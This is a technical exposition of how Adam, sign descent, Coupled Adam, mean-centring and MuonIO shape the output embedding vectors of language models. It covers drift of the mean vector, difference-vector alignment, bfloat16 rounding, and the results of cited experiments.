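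A tie between solutions does not mean that training picks a bad one. In this example, the third entry has zero gradient, so sign descent leaves it at its starting value while the other two grow steadily. With the starting values used before, $(2,1,3)$ and $(-1,-2,-3)$, and steps of 0.1, the cosine between the two difference vectors reaches 0.999 after about 1,160 steps. Gradient descent would need a time of about $10^{41}$. (The theorem for Adam excludes this exact case, since it assumes that every entry starts with a nonzero gradient.)

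The comparison reverses if the context vectors are changed slightly, to $(1,0,0.01)$ and $(0,1,0.01)$. Gradient descent moves the third entry of each difference vector by only about 0.03 in total. Sign descent moves it as fast as the other entries, in a direction that depends on which of the two contexts currently has the larger error for that pair. The pair starting at $(2,1,3)$ has the larger error on "He is a", so its third entry falls, while the other pair's rises. The cosine between the two difference vectors rises to 0.76 and then drops to 0.35 by the time each entry has moved by about 153. At that point both vectors are within about 1% of the best possible margin. They eventually align, because the third entries stop near −150 and 150 while the other entries keep growing. The margin can therefore converge quickly while the difference vectors point in quite different directions for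 a long time.

Adam on real text is less extreme than sign descent. When an entry's gradient keeps changing sign between batches, $m$ becomes much smaller than $\sqrt v$, so the entry moves by less than a full step. But Adam still treats each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. With gradient descent, rotating all the vectors at the start only rotates the result.

### Adam in the simulations

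Jiang and colleagues used Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001, to repeat their simulations in which training covers every masked context. The table compares the average cosines between output difference vectors for the same concept.

| Concepts | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

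Alignment does not require plain gradient descent. Adam's averages are lower in every row, but only the gaps for three and seven concepts are large compared with the standard errors, which for Adam are 0.015 and 0.012. With seven concepts, context differences are also less parallel, at 0.918 compared with 0.972.

These gaps could reflect a different limit or just slower progress. The comparison cannot distinguish the two because it matches neither learning rates nor final losses. The small number of dimensions in the simulations may also make a difference between the two methods harder to see. With more dimensions, more directions would be like the third coordinate in the example, where Adam's margin does not require the difference vectors to agree.

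### How Adam moves the mean output vector

Adam also moves the mean output vector. Plain gradient descent keeps this mean fixed because the gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary. Adam's running averages $m$ still sum to zero, since averaging is linear, but its updates do not, because Adam divides each token's $m$ by that token's own $\sqrt v$.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured $v$ during training and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency, with an average $R^2$ of 0.85 for the linear fits. A token's gradient is large mainly when the token is the correct answer, so its average squared gradient grows with frequency. The effective step size is therefore roughly proportional to one over the square root of the frequency.

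Suppose the gradients push one common token's output vector by +1 along a context vector and those of 100 rare tokens by −0.01 each, so the pushes cancel. If the common token is 10,000 times as frequent as each rare one, Adam multiplies the rare tokens' pushes by 100 relative to the common token's. The rare tokens' vectors then move by −1 each, and the sum is $1 - 100 = -99$. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so the mean output vector moves away from the context vector.

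In 2021, Biś and colleagues attributed this common drift to the gradient alone, since it moves every wrong token's vector away from the same context vector. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk object that the correct token's vector makes a larger move in the opposite direction, which cancels the combined movement of the others. The vectors drift together only if the step sizes are unequal.

### Coupled Adam

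To test this explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed one line of Adam. Their version, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's $v$ with the average over the vocabulary, separately for each coordinate. All tokens then have the same effective step size, so their updates sum to zero again. The rest of the network still uses ordinary Adam.

The experiments used GPT-2-style models of 125 to 760 million parameters, trained on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens with three random seeds each. Models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters were trained once per setting. The table gives the length of the mean output vector divided by the average length of an output vector.

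| Parameters | Training tokens | Mean, Adam | Mean, Coupled Adam | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

Coupling the step sizes removed most of the drift in every setting, but its effect on the loss is less clear. It lowered the loss in the smaller models once there was enough data, but raised it in the two largest models at the amount of data considered optimal for their size. With four times as much data, it lowered the loss in those two models by 0.001 and 0.002, which is too little to interpret from single runs.

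Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers multiplied the shared $v$ by factors from 1/32 to 32. The mean stayed between 0.01 and 0.06 of the average length, so the equality of the steps matters, not their size. In the second, they trained the token vectors using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a much higher learning rate, and kept Adam for the rest of the network. The mean again stayed near zero. The 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens reached a loss of 3.00, between the losses with ordinary Adam and Coupled Adam. A language model can therefore perform respectably when its output vectors are trained by a method close to the one in the proofs.

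The small drift that remains under Coupled Adam grows with model and data size. These models share one embedding table between input and output, and gradients from the input side need not sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that these gradients cause the drift but did not test this with separate tables.

The token vectors also performed much better on tests that compare their cosines with human ratings of word similarity. For the smallest model trained on 20 billion tokens, the average correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.57. Part of this gain comes from the position of the origin. A large component shared by all the vectors makes their cosines similar, so subtracting the mean from the ordinary model's vectors after training might also raise its score considerably.

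### Centring and rounding errors

In their 2026 experiments on output embedding centring, Stollenwerk and colleagues kept Adam's unequal steps but removed the drift by subtracting the mean output vector $\bar w$ from every output vector after each step. A second variant adds the penalty $\lambda \lVert \bar w\rVert^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ by default.

Subtracting the mean shifts every output vector by the same amount, so the predictions and all difference vectors stay the same. The gradients don't change either. An output vector's gradient depends only on the predictions and the context vectors. The gradient for a context vector is $\sum_y (q(y)-p(y))\,w_y$, and subtracting $\bar w$ from every $w_y$ doesn't change it because the factors $q(y)-p(y)$ sum to zero. In exact arithmetic, runs with and without centring therefore have the same difference vectors at every step, provided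 the model has separate input and output tables and no weight decay on the output vectors.

However, computers round numbers, and centring can reduce the rounding errors. The mean logit equals $\bar w\cdot h$, so a large mean output vector can give all tokens large logits with small differences between them. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with eleven logits, one of 128.5 and ten of 128. The correct probability of the first token is 0.142. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values in this range are 1 apart, so 128.5 is rounded to 128 and the probability falls to 0.091. After centring, the logits are about 0.45 and −0.05, which bfloat16 can represent much more accurately.

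The experiments covered five model sizes from 16 to 221 million parameters and seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, with and without weight tying. The researchers used high learning rates to imitate the instabilities of much larger models with less compute. They compared both variants against weight decay, the z-loss, soft-capped logits and no countermeasure. They measured sensitivity to the learning rate as the average amount by which the final loss exceeded the best loss, so lower values are better.

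| Method | All sizes, separate tables | 221 million, separate tables | 221 million, tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.306–0.508 | 0.412 | 0.330 |
| Weight decay | 0.102–0.381 | 0.253 | 0.356 |
| z-loss | 0.033–0.235 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capped logits | 0.024–0.073 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| Penalty on the mean | 0.027–0.056 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| Subtracting the mean | 0.028–0.061 | 0.061 | 0.066 |

Both forms of centring were more stable than the z-loss and about as stable as soft-capping. Whether a run diverges is partly random, so Stollenwerk and colleagues reasonably do not rank the two forms of centring and soft-capping against each other. At learning rates where ordinary training converged, subtracting the mean hardly changed the spread of the logits, as the theory predicts.

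The z-loss works less directly. It is zero when the softmax denominator $Z$ equals 1, for instance when all 50,304 logits are −10.8, so it neither pulls the mean logit to zero nor limits how negative an individual logit can become. It was also harder to tune. Its best setting was $\lambda = 0.1$, a thousand times the usual value, and training failed badly at $\lambda = 100$, whereas the penalty on the mean worked about equally well from $10^{-4}$ to 100. Even at its best setting, the z-loss had a sensitivity of 0.101 for the largest model.

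### An optimizer for the output layer

Ma and colleagues designed MuonIO for the input and output tables that Muon leaves to AdamW. They start from a bound on how far a step can change the predictions. If a step changes the output vectors by $\delta_y$, the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities (half the sum of their absolute differences) is at most

$$\tfrac12 \,\max_y \lVert \delta_y\rVert \,\lVert h\rVert .$$

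The longest change to any output vector therefore limits the effect of the whole step. The resulting update rescales every token's averaged gradient to the same length, so all tokens with a nonzero gradient move equally far at each step.

The researchers trained LLaMA-style models with separate input and output embedding tables and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The baseline used Muon, with AdamW for the two tables and separately tuned learning rates.

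| Parameters | Muon with AdamW | MuonIO |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 28.50 | 28.37 |
| 130 million | 24.24 | 23.62 |
| 1 billion | 14.53 | 14.37 |

The figures for the two smaller sizes average the best three of five runs, which makes every method look better than it would if all five were counted. At 1 billion parameters, the gain of 0.15 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.13 across MuonIO's three runs. MuonIO certainly saves memory, because it stores one running average per entry instead of two.

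The mean output vector should drift under MuonIO too, because moving every token's vector the same distance does not make the updates sum to zero. After a context with one correct token, that token's vector moves one unit along the context vector and all the others move one unit the opposite way. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for the softmax's shift invariance. They describe a related 2026 method by Lau and Su that does, for models with separate tables, by centring the averaged gradients and removing common shifts of the logits.

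MuonIO's norm suits difference vectors better than Adam's does. It measures a matrix by the Euclidean length of its longest row. Under this norm, in the example with contexts $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, $(1,-1,0)$ is again the only best direction for every pair. If MuonIO maximizes the margin under its own norm, as steepest-descent methods do in simpler two-class problems, the shared-direction argument would apply to it. Fan and colleagues do not cover this norm.

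### The drift and the difference vectors

The runs with Coupled Adam and stochastic gradient descent are good evidence that unequal step sizes cause most of the drift shared by all tokens. This drift does not explain why "woman" minus "man" points the same way as "queen" minus "king", because it cancels in every difference vector. Subtracting the mean output vector cannot test the explanation for this match in direction, because it does not change the difference vectors.

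Coupled Adam does alter the difference vectors, because it changes how far each token moves relative to the others. Under ordinary Adam, rare tokens take larger steps away from the context vectors than common ones. If the second token of each concept pair is usually the rarer one, the difference vectors come to share a component that reflects frequency rather than the concept. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the longer vectors tended to belong to rare tokens under ordinary Adam and to common tokens under Coupled Adam. They did not measure difference vectors for concept pairs.

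Their 125-million-parameter models would suit such a measurement because they differ only in whether Adam, Coupled Adam or stochastic gradient descent trained the token vectors. If pairs of vectors matched for token frequency were equally parallel under all three optimizers, Adam's unequal steps could not be the main reason for the alignment. To test whether zero probabilities are the reason, researchers would have to keep the optimizer fixed and change which tokens can follow which contexts.
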